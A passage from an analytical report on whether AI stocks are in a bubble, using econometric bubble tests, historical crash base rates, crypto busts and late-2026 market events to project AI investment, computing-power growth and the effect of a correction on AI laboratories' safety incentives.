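| Broadcom, Palantir | shorter and weaker episodes |
| Apple, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Tesla, ASML | no sustained bubble |

The new test is clearly more selective, but these results are weaker than they look. Sarkar and Wells set the alarm level so that simulated prices with no bubble exceed it about one time in ten, so we would expect about one false alarm among 12 unrelated shares at any given date. Requiring the signal to last two months removes some false alarms, but testing every day adds others. Only Micron's 95% confidence interval for $\delta$ lay entirely above 1. Sarkar and Wells also give two different sets of dates for Nvidia's bubble, one of which, shown in their charts, is January to August 2024.

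A bubble can end in this test without a crash. With 1,000 days of data, the statistic has to rise above about 0.7 to signal the start of a bubble, but the bubble ends when it falls below about 3.5. So the test can signal the end of a bubble while the price still counts as explosive under the starting rule. By this test, Nvidia's bubble collapsed in September 2024, but its shares reached a new high of about $147 that November. Its revenue nearly doubled in the year to October 2024, which could explain much of the price rise.

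The new test finds a bubble in both bitcoin and ether from January to June 2021, but bitcoin's crash began only after a higher peak that November. The test allows only one bubble per asset, so it can't date the other cycles. It finds no bubble in the Nasdaq as a whole between 2020 and 2026.

In *AI Boom or Bubble?*, Defend, Lepetit and Roncalli (2026) of Amundi, a large European asset manager, found no explosive valuations in AI. They tested the price-earnings ratio (a share's price divided by yearly earnings per share) of the S&P 500 companies whose shares move most closely with AI. Those shares gained 267% from 2023 to 2025, but earnings grew even faster, so their average price-earnings ratio fell from about 40 to 34. The estimated $\delta$ was 0.991, compared with 1.078 for technology, media and telecoms shares from 1997 to 1999.

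The two studies can both be right. If a price is explosive but its ratio to earnings isn't, earnings have kept up with the price. That is good evidence against a bubble if the earnings last, but Cisco and Coinbase both had excellent earnings just before their shares collapsed. Memory makers like Micron are especially hard to judge because their profits swing so much that their shares often look cheapest shortly before profits fall.

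Amundi's test also has limited power. It only just detected the dot-com bubble at the 1% significance level, with a statistic of 2.453 against a threshold of 2.438. Defend and colleagues reselect the AI companies every month, so the average ratio can fall because expensive shares have left the group. Amundi also earns fees from funds that own such shares.

### Predicting the date of a crash

In the late 1990s the physicist Didier Sornette and his colleagues developed a model that tries to estimate when a bubble will end. They called it the log-periodic power law:

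$$\ln p(t) = A + (t_c - t)^m \left[ B + C \cos\big(\omega \ln(t_c - t) - \phi\big) \right]$$

The price at time $t$ is $p(t)$, $t_c$ is the critical time, $B$ is negative, and $m$ lies between 0 and 1. The idea is that traders increasingly copy one another, which raises the risk of a crash, so the price has to grow faster to compensate people for continuing to hold the asset.

To see what the formula implies, leave out the cosine and suppose that $A$ is the logarithm of $100, $B$ is −1, $m$ is 0.5, and time is in years:

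| Time left until $t_c$ | Price |
|---|---|
| 12 months | $37 |
| 3 months | $61 |
| about 3 weeks | $78 |
| none | $100 |

The price takes nine months to rise from $37 to $61, but the last rise of 28% takes only three weeks. The growth rate would become infinite at $t_c$. No real price can grow infinitely fast, so the boom has to end by then. In the model, $t_c$ is the most likely time for a crash, but a crash can come earlier, or the boom can fade without one. The cosine adds waves that get shorter as $t_c$ approaches. If $\omega$ is about 9, each wave lasts half as long as the one before.

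The main difficulty is estimating seven numbers from one price curve. Moving the start of the data by a few weeks can move $t_c$ by months. Wang and Chen accept that such models can detect bubble-like acceleration but warn that the models need careful calibration.

Spencer Wheatley, Sornette and colleagues applied the model to bitcoin in *Are Bitcoin bubbles predictable?* (2019). They estimated a fundamental value from the number of active users and found at least four bubbles in which the price rose far above it. For each bubble, the model fitted to data from before the peak gave a range of dates consistent with the crash, but the researchers already knew when the crashes had happened. In March 2018 they also made a forecast in advance, predicting many months of volatile, sideways prices. This was roughly right until November, when the price halved in about a month. In 2002, Sornette and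 Wei-Xing Zhou had wrongly predicted a severe fall in US shares from early 2003 into 2004. The S&P 500 rose 26% in 2003.

### Bitcoin's four-year cycle

Many crypto traders use a simpler rule, based on the halving of the number of new coins every four years. Each of the four halvings so far came 12 to 18 months before a major peak. If peaks came at random times, the chance of all four falling in the same six-month part of the cycle would be under 1%.

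That calculation overstates the evidence for the rule, because traders noticed the pattern after seeing the early peaks. They also leave out April 2013, when the price more than halved within days of a record. Only the peaks of 2021 and 2025 were real tests. The rule passed both, which is some evidence for it, but with so many rival theories, a few would probably pass two tests by luck. The supposed cause also gets weaker each time. The 2024 halving cut the supply of new coins by about 450 a day, worth less than $30 million, in a market that traded tens of billions of dollars a day.

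The "stock-to-flow" model made more precise predictions and did much worse. An anonymous investor called PlanB published it in 2019. It relates bitcoin's total value to the number of existing coins divided by the number created each year:

$$\text{total value} = e^{14.6} \times \left(\frac{\text{stock}}{\text{flow}}\right)^{3.3}$$

Each halving roughly doubles bitcoin's stock-to-flow ratio, so the model implies that bitcoin's value rises about tenfold every four years. The first price peak since 2019 was 3.5 times the previous peak, and the second was 1.8 times the first. After the 2024 halving, the formula gives a price of about $800,000, over six times the highest price so far. PlanB fitted the model to about ten years of monthly data, but that period included only two halvings.

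### How often do booms end in crashes?

A forecaster can avoid some of these problems by counting what happened after many past booms. In *Bubbles for Fama*, Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2017) found 40 run-ups between 1928 and 2012 in which a US industry's shares at least doubled in two years and beat the market by at least 100 percentage points. In 21 of them, or 53%, the industry's shares fell by at least 40% from a peak within the next two years. An industry picked at any time had a 14% chance of such a fall. They also repeated the count for other countries and other sizes of run-up.

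| Minimum rise in two years, and minimum lead over the market | US run-ups | Share that crashed | Run-ups abroad | Share that crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% | 237 | 36% |
| 75% | 77 | 36% | 153 | 42% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | 107 | 50% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% | 74 | 53% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | 51 | 67% |

After such a run-up, industries' returns over the next two years averaged about zero, the same as the market's. The 21 industries that crashed lost 42% on average, and the other 19 gained 46%. Holding cash would have been better by about 10%, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. Before crashing, those 21 industries rose by another 30% on average, over about six months. Fama was therefore right that a steep rise doesn't predict poor average returns, although it does predict a higher risk of a crash.

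Some bubble signs helped to separate the run-ups that crashed from those that didn't. Crashes were more common when volatility had been rising, when many companies had issued new shares, when the youngest companies had gained the most, and when most of the rise had come in the second year. Trading volume didn't help, because trading was just as heavy in the run-ups that didn't crash. Sales growth didn't help much either. So the two facts that people cite most often about AI, retail investors' excitement and the real revenue, may be of little use in predicting whether a crash will follow.

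The sample is also effectively smaller than 40, because the 21 crashes fall into about eight market-wide booms. Five of the crashes date from 1999 and 2000. In *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024*, Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler (2026) looked at the market as a whole. In 232 years they found only 65 months in which US share prices had doubled over the previous three years, and many of those months belong to the same boom. Within five years, prices had doubled again in seven cases and had lost the whole gain in ten. They write that precise odds from so few cases "should be treated as anecdote, not evidence."

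Goetzmann and colleagues found that booms make both large gains and large losses more likely. This conflicts with Greenwood and colleagues' finding that only crashes became more likely. But Goetzmann and colleagues looked at industries that had doubled in one year rather than two, and used a different benchmark.

Counting innovations gives a much higher figure. In *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (2018), Alina Sorescu and colleagues examined 51 major innovations from 1825 to 2000 and found bubbles in the shares of the companies behind 73% of them. The bubbles were larger when the innovation was more radical, more visible to the public, and more likely to become useful as others built on it. AI would score highly on all three. But they defined a bubble only as a rapid rise followed by a decline, so 73% isn't the chance of a 40% crash within two years. On average, the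 companies' shares also did better than expected from the start of the bubble to its end.

### Does talk of a bubble predict a crash?

Christian Stolborg and Robin Greenwood studied what people said about individual US shares before the shares crashed. According to The Evidence-Based Investor, they collected 5,306 episodes over 43 years in which a highly valued share doubled within a year and then lost at least half its value within two years. Fewer than 10% of news articles about these shares mentioned overvaluation or a bubble, even after the crash had begun. Analysts expected a 52% return over the next year when the price was at its peak. According to the abstract in The Capital Spectator's *Research Review* (2025), the risk of a crash was highest when forecasts were most optimistic.

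The investment strategist Joachim Klement draws a reassuring lesson in *If people talk about a bubble, it's unlikely to crash soon*. He points out that articles calling Yahoo a bubble were most common in 1997 and 1998, and about half as common when the bubble burst. GameStop in 2021 was an exception, since journalists called it a bubble before it crashed.

The headline overstates the evidence, because every share in the sample crashed. Suppose articles mention a bubble for 8% of the shares that crash. If they also mention one for 4% of the booming shares that don't crash, a mention should double our estimate of the odds of a crash. If the figure is 16%, a mention should halve it. We can't tell which is true from a sample of crashes alone.

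Owen Lamont of the fund manager Acadian takes nearly the opposite view. In *The myth that talking about bubbles prevents bubbles*, he suggests that if you have to ask whether you are in a bubble, you probably are, or are getting close. This is a rule of thumb that he doesn't claim to have tested. He also makes the useful point that Greenwood and Stolborg studied single shares. Journalists could write constantly about an AI bubble but rarely apply the word to a particular company, so the study is little help in interpreting today's headlines.

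### A worked forecast

Bayes' rule shows how to combine a base rate with a bubble sign:

$$\frac{P(\text{crash} \mid \text{sign})}{P(\text{no crash} \mid \text{sign})} = \frac{P(\text{crash})}{P(\text{no crash})} \times \frac{P(\text{sign} \mid \text{crash})}{P(\text{sign} \mid \text{no crash})}$$

By the end of 2024, Amundi's AI companies had gained 192% in two years, while the S&P 500 had gained 57%. AI had easily passed the 100% mark, which gives a forecaster starting odds of 21 to 19, or a 53% chance of a crash within two years. But AI had also passed the 125% mark, and that row gives 76%. A year later, the two-year gain had dropped to 96%, or 49 points more than the market, and the nearest row gives only 20%. AI shares were more expensive by then, so the fall in the estimate mostly reflects the choice of a two-year window.

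The forecaster can adjust the 53% estimate of a crash by looking at how much of the two-year gain came in the second year. For AI shares at the end of 2024, it was 105 percentage points. The average was 123 points in run-ups that crashed and 91 in those that didn't. If both groups follow a bell curve with the spread that Greenwood and colleagues report, AI's figure is about 1.1 times as likely in a run-up that crashes as in one that doesn't, which raises the estimate to 55%.

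The price of US shares relative to their average earnings over ten years seems much more informative. This ratio averaged 25 in run-ups that crashed and 19 in the others, and it was about 37 at the end of 2024. By the same method, a ratio of 37 is about 200 times as likely in run-ups that crash as in the others, which would make a crash almost certain. But the only run-ups in the sample with a ratio above 35 were the five from 1999 and 2000. These arguably all belong to one bubble, so the forecast depends almost entirely on whether they are counted as five cases or one.

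| Treatment of the high ratio | How many times as likely before a crash | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 1 | 53% |
| Count the five industries as one case | 3.3 | 79% |
| Count them as five cases | 10 | 92% |
| Fit bell curves | about 200 | over 99% |

The two middle rows add half a case to each count so that an outcome with no past examples isn't treated as impossible. An estimate near the top of the table seems more sensible than one near the bottom, because a single bubble can't justify near-certainty. We won't be able to tell from the outcome which estimate was best, because a crash would be unsurprising under all four.

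Bitcoin's history can't show how often a warning sign appears in booms that don't crash, because all five of its major booms ended in a crash. Suppose heavy retail speculation was present in all five. A common correction for small samples then puts the chance of seeing it before a crash at six in seven, or 86%. If it also appears in 80% of booms that don't crash, seeing it in AI raises the estimated chance of a crash from 53% to 54%. If it appears in only 20% of them, the estimate rises to 83%. Nothing in bitcoin's history favours either figure, but the finding that trading was equally heavy in both groups of US industries suggests that the smaller change is closer to the truth.

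## When prices fall, how far does investment fall?

After a crash, investment usually falls later than prices and by less, but the size of the fall depends heavily on where the money comes from. In the busts of 2018 and 2022, the main sources of money for new crypto projects shrank by more than 80%, while bitcoin miners ended both busts with more computing power than they had at the start. As of early December 2026, the largest AI companies showed little sign of cutting their spending, even though Nvidia's shares had almost halved. Some smaller companies were already finding it harder to borrow.

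### How share prices affect investment

A fall in share prices reduces investment only if companies can then raise less money or want to spend less. The fall itself leaves a company's data centres and cash unchanged.

A lower share price makes it more expensive for a company to raise money. If a company worth $100 billion sells $10 billion of new shares, the buyers get 9% of it. If its value has halved, they get 17%. Lenders usually charge higher interest too. Take a $1 billion data centre that earns $120 million a year after running costs and depreciation, and carries $800 million of debt. At 8% interest, its owners keep $56 million a year, a 28% return on their $200 million. At 13%, they keep $16 million, or 8%, a poor return for the risk when US government bonds pay about 5%. So a few extra percentage points of interest can stop a project that has a willing customer. Some data-centre projects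 were already close to breaking even before the autumn sell-off, according to 董's *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了*.

Using chips as collateral makes the fall in investment worse. A lender that expects chips to resell for less will lend less against them, so the borrower needs more of its own money when its low share price makes selling shares a more expensive way to raise it.

Falling prices can also make managers less confident, though a rich company may ignore them for a while. Meta's shares lost about three quarters of their value between September 2021 and November 2022. Its capital expenditure rose from $19 billion in 2021 to $32 billion in 2022, then fell 12% to $28 billion in 2023. The spending took about a year to fall, even though it was part of the reason shareholders were unhappy.

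Signed contracts delay the effect further. According to *Anthropic’s $1.3 trillion debut buys time to pay down future AI bills* (Cirrone and Chu, 2026), the money from Anthropic's listing covers about one year of its computing costs, and the company can't cancel many of the deals that come due later. Its computing bill for 2027 therefore depends very little on its share price. But such contracts support investment only while the buyer can pay.

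### What fell after crypto's busts

The table shows what happened after two of bitcoin's peaks. The token sale figures come from the research firm TokenData, the venture funding figures from Galaxy, and the developer figures from Electric Capital. Galaxy and Electric Capital have since revised some of their figures.

| | After the peak of December 2017 | After the peak of November 2021 |
|---|---|---|
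| Bitcoin's price | down 84% in a year | down 78% in a year |
| Money for new projects | token sales down 98% between the first quarters of 2018 and 2019 | venture funding down 79% between the first and fourth quarters of 2022, and 85% by the end of 2023 |
| Bitcoin's total computing power | up fourfold by October 2018, then down 31% by December | up by about half in 13 months, with one fall of 11% along the way |
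| Active developers | down a few percent in a year | up 5% in 2022, then down 24% in the year to October 2023 |
| Jobs | ConsenSys, a large Ethereum company, cut 13% of its staff in December 2018 | Coinbase's staff grew 21% in 2022, then shrank 24% in 2023 |

Venture funding for crypto start-ups was $13 billion in the first quarter of 2022, one quarter after bitcoin's peak. It fell to $2.7 billion in the last quarter of that year, and then to $2.4 billion, $2.3 billion, $2.0 billion and $1.9 billion in the four quarters of 2023, even though bitcoin's price rose by about 150% during 2023. Rising interest rates, a fall in venture funding for other start-ups, and the FTX fraud, which had embarrassed many funds, also contributed to the decline.

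Venture funding held up much better in the earlier bust. It rose in 2018 and fell by only about a third in 2019, probably because funds still had money they had raised during the boom. Token sales collapsed faster because their buyers were mostly individuals, who could stop buying at any time.

Computing power grew during both busts as miners received the machines they had ordered in the boom. Miners ran these machines as long as the coins they produced were worth more than the electricity they used. In 2018, computing power started to fall only in November, eleven months after bitcoin's price peaked, when the price halved again. Computing power reached a new high the following June.

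By far the largest fall in bitcoin's computing power in those years had a political cause. Computing power dropped by about 45% between May and July 2021, when China shut down its miners. Bitcoin's price fell too, but it was still far above the cost of the electricity most machines needed to mine one bitcoin. Computing power took until January 2022 to recover, as miners shipped their machines to the United States, Kazakhstan and elsewhere. An AI company that can't get permission to build would find it much harder to move than the miners did, since it needs a suitable building and a large power connection.

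Employment and developer numbers also responded late to falling prices. Coinbase announced in June 2022 that it would cut 18% of its staff, but it had hired so many people earlier that year that it still ended 2022 with more employees than it started with. Most of the developers who left in 2023 were newcomers.

AI laboratories and start-ups resemble the crypto companies that depended on venture funding. Data centres resemble mining machines, but their income is less secure because they need customers, whereas bitcoin's software pays miners whether or not anybody wants their services. US telecoms companies in the dot-com bust are therefore probably a better guide to how far AI investment could fall. Their capital expenditure fell from about $118 billion in 2000 to about $57 billion in 2003, according to the trade group USTelecom. Most of that fall came in 2002, long after share prices had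 begun to drop.

### AI shares from October to December 2026

The Nasdaq and Nvidia both reached records on 6 October 2026. In mid-October, data-centre and cloud shares slid after a downgrade by Barclays and a warning from the research firm Gartner about spending on AI infrastructure, according to *Data centre and cloud shares slide amid AI gloom* (Kobie, 2026). On 30 October the Nasdaq lost another 2.9%, after the biggest technology companies reported their spending and the chip maker Intel gave a weak forecast.

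Democrats did very well in the midterm elections in early November, and voters in several places backed moratoriums on new data centres. On 5 November the Nasdaq fell 5.5%, to 11.9% below its record (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). Nvidia fell 9.3% and AMD 17.3%. UBS analysts estimated that construction pauses could put at risk about 30% of the US data-centre capacity due to open in 2028, The Korea Times reported.

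Nvidia's shares fell 14% on 20 November, although the company had just reported strong results and raised its revenue forecast. According to Bomey, they were then 47.5% below their level of 6 October, and the wider market was in a correction, with the Nasdaq down 17.9% and the S&P 500 down 11.6%.

Anthropic had listed the day before, at $83 a share. Its shares rose as high as $115.10 on the first day and closed just above $97, then closed at $88.91 on 20 November. On 24 November they fell below the offer price for the first time (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*). They touched a low of $73.85 that week and closed at $106.45 on 30 November, a rise of 44% within days. Part of that rise was a 15.9% jump on 30 November, when chief executive Dario Amodei said that Anthropic was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks. Other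 AI shares also rose that day, so it is hard to tell what investors thought of the delay. Investors had evidently changed their guesses about Anthropic's earnings over the next few decades, or about what other investors would pay, since the likely earnings themselves can't have changed by 44% in a week.

By the end of November the S&P 500 was only about 6% below its record, according to AP's *Wall Street ends month on first 2-day winning streak in weeks* (2026). Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq reached 24,800 on 1 December. That was about 10% below its peak.

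The recovery didn't last the week. On 4 December the Nasdaq fell 2.37%, to about 12% below its record, and Nvidia fell 7.81%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Nvidia was reportedly going to miss the deadline for filing its quarterly accounts, and The Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI was behind its revenue targets.

### Which causes concern AI's value?

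A forecaster of AI investment needs to know whether shares fell because investors expect AI to earn less or for some other reason. OpenAI's flat revenue is clearly bad news about what AI will earn. The Huang scandal isn't, because Nvidia's customers want its chips whoever runs the company. The accounting inquiry could be either. A technical fault in the accounts would matter only to Nvidia's shareholders, but if Nvidia had overstated its sales, demand for AI chips would be weaker than it had appeared.

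Higher interest rates make AI's future earnings worth less today and data centres more expensive to finance. They probably contributed to the general slide but don't explain the worst days. The yield on ten-year US government bonds fell from 4.90% to 4.84% on 5 November and from 5.08% to 5.02% on 4 December, which on its own should have helped share prices.

Other companies' shares offer another check. During trading on 4 December, Broadcom was down 7.8% and AMD 8%, slightly more than Nvidia, although neither had a late filing or a scandal. Most US shares rose that day, according to AP's *Nvidia and other AI stocks drag down Wall Street* (2026). This suggests that the news about OpenAI mattered more than the news about Nvidia. On 20 November, by contrast, Nvidia fell far more than the Nasdaq, so its own troubles were probably a large part of the reason. (This is a crude method, since a scandal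 at Nvidia can also scare people out of AMD.)

Limits on data centres are harder to classify. If companies can't build, Nvidia sells fewer chips, but the owners of existing data centres may be able to charge more. Investment falls either way, because a moratorium stops construction even when demand for computing power is high.

### Have companies cut their spending?

The biggest companies hadn't cut their investment plans when they last reported, in late October. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, puts planned capital expenditure for 2026 at $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft, up to $145 billion for Meta and up to $88 billion for SpaceX, a total of up to $828 billion. The first four planned to spend up to $740 billion, compared with at most about $670 billion at the start of the year. But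 they published these plans before the worst of the fall in share prices, so their next results, due around the end of January 2027, will be much better evidence.

They also have less room to spend than their profits suggest. In the third quarter, only Microsoft covered its capital investments with money from its operations. The other four had to use savings or outside money. 董 reports that large cloud companies had issued almost $160 billion of bonds in 2026, and that the extra yield investors wanted for holding them had risen by about a quarter of a percentage point. That increase is too small to stop Amazon from building anything, but it means the largest companies now depend partly on the credit markets.

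Credit had started to tighten for weaker borrowers before the share prices fell. CleanSpark, a bitcoin miner that is developing a data centre for Meta, had to offer large concessions to sell $2.3 billion of bonds, according to The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets*. It sold them at 98.5 cents on the dollar with 7.875% interest, and promised to repay the principal in instalments. All four high-yield data-centre bonds sold since July had gone at a discount, compared with three of the previous ten. At that point no borrower had withdrawn a major deal.

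By mid-November some deals had shrunk or stalled:

- QTS, a data-centre company that belongs to the investment firm Blackstone, cut a debt sale from about $800 million to $300 million. It could have raised the full amount by paying more but chose not to, according to Ad Valorem's *QTS Cuts Its AI Debt Sale By About 60%* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report.
- Some smaller AI cloud companies shelved bond sales, and banks tightened their terms even for projects with a guarantee from a large technology company, according to The Culled Criterion's *Credit Desks Cool on AI Debt After the Ballot Shock* (2026), an AI-assisted site that relays Reuters.
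- Three data-centre and energy companies, AirTrunk, Firmus and SB Energy, paused or withdrew share offerings in October, according to the blog post *Data-center listings pulled and bonds dumped as AI stocks sell off* (Mark, 2026).
- OpenAI cut its fundraising target, and the rating agency S&P Global lowered its outlook for Meta's credit to negative, as reported by Ma (2026), in *AI boom hits a wall on Wall Street*.

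Yet Anthropic raised more than $90 billion during the sell-off, and CoreWeave found plenty of lenders for its $4.35 billion loan backed by a Meta contract. Investors were charging more for risk and avoiding some borrowers, but they were still funding AI.

Forecasts have fallen most for the smaller companies. According to 中财网's *AI新云数据中心资本开支将砍40% 增长前景大幅下修* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence on 7 December cut its forecast for 2027–2030 capital expenditure by AI cloud specialists such as CoreWeave and Nebius by about 40%, from $1.27 trillion to $755 billion. It cut its forecast for Microsoft by 11% and for Amazon by only 2%. These are guesses by one group of analysts, but the pattern makes sense because the specialists depend most on outside funding.

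*Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) reports that companies that rent out chips say they have customers lined up for years. Spending forecasts can fall despite this demand, because a cloud company can sell all the computing power it has today and still fail to finance a building that would open in 2028.

### Three scenarios for 2027 and 2028

This estimate starts from capital expenditure of about $920 billion in 2026. The five large companies account for about $800 billion, slightly below the top of their planned range. The AI cloud specialists account for roughly $120 billion, which Bloomberg Intelligence's forecast implies if their spending grows by 40% in 2027 and 8% a year after that. The total includes some spending on things other than AI, such as warehouses and rockets.

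In the first scenario, AI share prices recover to their October 2026 level during 2027, and laboratories' revenue keeps growing fast. In the second, AI shares as a group fall to half their October level and stay there, but lenders still fund borrowers with good contracts. In the third, shares also halve, and lenders refuse most new loans to companies without large profits of their own. The table gives the assumed change in spending each year.

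| Scenario | Five large companies, 2027 | Five large companies, 2028 | AI cloud specialists, 2027 | AI cloud specialists, 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices recover | +20% to +30% | +5% to +20% | +40% to +80% | +8% to +40% |
| Shares fall by half | 0% to +10% | −20% to 0% | −20% to 0% | −50% to −20% |
| Credit also closes | −20% to −5% | −40% to −20% | −60% to −40% | −50% to 0% |

These ranges are judgements, and reasonable people could choose quite different ones. The first follows bank forecasts from April 2026 that AI capital expenditure would reach $1 trillion in 2027. The second resembles Meta in 2022 and 2023, when its share price fell while its spending rose, and spending dropped a year later. The worst case in the third is about as bad as the telecoms bust but faster, because chips make up a large share of AI spending and companies can stop ordering chips sooner than they can abandon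 a half-finished building.

Investment isn't the same as computing power, because chips last for years and new ones do more per dollar. The research group Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the world's AI computing power had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If it also did so in 2026, about 70% of the computing power in place at the end of the year was new. Epoch AI has also estimated that chips' performance per dollar improves by about 30% a year. If nobody retires any chips and the share of spending that goes on chips stays the same, then

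$$\frac{K_{2028}}{K_{2026}} = 1 + 0.7\left(1.3 \times \frac{I_{2027}}{I_{2026}} + 1.3^2 \times \frac{I_{2028}}{I_{2026}}\right)$$

where $K$ is computing power at the end of the year and $I$ is investment during it. If investment stayed at $920 billion for both years, computing power would still roughly triple.

| Scenario | Investment in 2027 | Investment in 2028 | Computing power at the end of 2028, compared with 2026 |
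|---|---|---|---|
| Prices recover | $1.13–1.26 trillion | $1.19–1.55 trillion | 3.6–4.2 times |
| Shares fall by half | $0.90–1.00 trillion | $0.69–0.98 trillion | 2.8–3.2 times |
| Credit also closes | $0.69–0.83 trillion | $0.41–0.68 trillion | 2.2–2.7 times |

Between the most extreme scenarios, investment in 2028 differs by a factor of almost four, but computing power differs by a factor of less than two. Even if credit becomes unavailable and investment falls by half, total computing power more than doubles in two years, much as bitcoin's grew through both of its busts. This could be wrong mainly if owners switch off chips that no longer earn more than their electricity costs, as miners did in late 2018.

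Growth also slows a lot in the first scenario. If computing power followed the trend of 3.3-fold growth a year, it would grow about elevenfold in two years. With performance per dollar improving by 30% a year, investment would have to grow about 2.5-fold each year to keep up, reaching $2.3 trillion in 2027, more than twice what the banks forecast. Even if performance per dollar improved by 60% a year, computing power in the first scenario would grow only 4.7–5.5-fold in two years, still far below the trend. Growth in computing power therefore seems likely to slow by 2028 whether or not there is a crash.

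The effect on training is less certain, because laboratories choose how much of their computing power to use for it. Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán of Epoch AI found in *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year* (2024) that the computation used to train the most advanced models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, or 16- to 25-fold every two years. If the largest training runs keep the same share of the world's computing power, they will grow by only 3.6–4.2 times in the first scenario and 2.2–2.7 times in the third. To stay on the old trend, they would need a share roughly four to seven times as large in the first scenario and six to eleven times as large in the third. That may be possible for a while, since a single run uses a small part of the total, and a bust could make computing power cheaper for laboratories that still have cash. But laboratories would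 have to take the extra computing power from paying customers or other research.

Limits on construction could matter about as much as a crash, and a forecaster who watches only share prices would miss them. If prices recover but the 30% of new US capacity that UBS considered at risk does not open in 2028, and the rest of the world loses the same proportion, computing power would grow by 3.2–3.6 times in two years. That is close to the top of the range for the scenario in which shares fall by half.

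## How would a correction change the incentives of AI laboratories?

A correction would probably slow AI development somewhat, but it would also push laboratories that are short of money to take more risks. Studies of airlines and other workplaces suggest that financial strain makes companies less careful, though usually not by much. Crypto's history is more mixed, because some of its worst compliance failures began during booms, when companies were growing too fast to check what their customers were doing.

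### Who pays for each laboratory

Much depends on where a laboratory gets its money.

| Laboratory | Main source of money | Likely response if capital became scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's profits from advertising and cloud computing | carry on at a pace Alphabet chooses, and hire from weaker rivals |
| Meta's AI laboratories | Meta's advertising profits | carry on, perhaps more slowly, while Meta cuts elsewhere |
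| Anthropic | customers, and the money from its listing | live on its savings, but find new money or smaller commitments later |
| OpenAI | customers, and new private investment | accept worse terms, raise revenue quickly, or build less |

Researchers at Google DeepMind and Meta don't have to persuade outside investors, but they compete for money with the rest of their company. Meta cut about 21,000 jobs after its share price collapsed in 2022, but kept building data centres. Its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, holds a majority of the votes, as Google's founders do at Alphabet, so unhappy shareholders could sell their shares but couldn't stop the spending.

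According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from its listing and the accompanying private sale. About $10 billion of that came from Google, which in return cut the further financing Anthropic could request from $20 billion to $10 billion. That exchange would help Anthropic in a slump, because it already has the cash, whereas the financing came with conditions. But Anthropic also has $895 billion of commitments and leases, which it can't pay from savings.

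OpenAI is in the weakest position. It first sought $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, then cut this to about $20 billion at $1.25 trillion after some investors reduced their commitments (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*). In early December it was still struggling to close the smaller round. Investors complained that its finances were opaque and that it was spending cash too quickly (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*).

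OpenAI isn't about to run out of money. Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) relays reports that OpenAI had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September. If all of that is cash, it would last almost three years at the projected 2026 rate of $45 billion a year. A lower valuation wouldn't do much harm by itself either. If OpenAI's value halved to $625 billion, it could still raise $45 billion by selling about 7% of the company, assuming it found buyers.

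OpenAI's bills are growing. It has promised to spend about $750 billion on computing power through 2030, an average of at least $150 billion a year, and its annualized revenue is about $50 billion. It told investors to expect revenue of $105 billion in 2027. If revenue stays flat instead, OpenAI will have $55 billion less than planned that year and will have to raise the difference, postpone some of its computing contracts, or earn more from its users, for instance by showing them more advertisements.

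### Why a correction might reduce risk

Some people think AI is dangerous mainly because companies are building it faster than anyone can learn to control it. On that view, a correction would help by leaving laboratories with less computing power, fewer rivals, and less worry about falling behind.

Computing power would grow more slowly, but the delay might be modest. Assuming steady growth, even if share prices halved and credit became unavailable, computing power at the end of 2028 would be only about eight months behind where it would be if prices recovered. Laboratories could shorten the delay in their largest training runs by taking computing power from other uses.

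An eight-month delay could still help safety research if every laboratory slowed down equally. But *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A correction that hit only American companies could use up most of that lead, and people who fear losing to China would then argue for going faster.

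In theory, having fewer rivals can reduce danger, but a correction would mostly remove small laboratories that have little revenue. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams racing to build a powerful AI, where taking more care slows a team down. In this model, adding teams can make a disaster more likely, partly because the leader is then more likely to have a rival close behind. If the laboratory in tenth place closes, however, the gap between first and second place doesn't change, so the leader has no more time to be careful.

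A general slowdown would widen the gap between the leading laboratory and its follower, measured in time. Suppose the leader is three months ahead and both then progress at half speed. The follower now needs six months to reach the leader's current position, so the leader could spend six months on safety without losing first place. The leader gains this extra time only if both slow down. If the leader has to raise money and the follower has a rich parent company, the follower may catch up.

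A correction also seems unlikely to make laboratories worry less about falling behind. When money becomes scarce, investors who could once back several laboratories put what they have into the likely winners. Falling behind already does OpenAI more harm than it did a year ago. OpenAI wanted to close its funding round before Anthropic listed because the two companies draw on similar investors, and Landymore quotes an investor in both who called OpenAI "the biggest loser" from Anthropic's listing.

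### Why a correction might raise risk

A laboratory that needs revenue has a reason to release its next model early. OpenAI's revenue stopped growing partly because GPT-6.2, its November model, sold less well than the company had hoped, according to accounts relayed by Radar Digital. The obvious remedy is to release a better model soon. But laboratories also hurried when money was easy to raise. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week in May 2024, and the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that testers were getting days for work that had once taken months. Competition was enough to make laboratories rush their testing, and a shortage of money would make them rush more.

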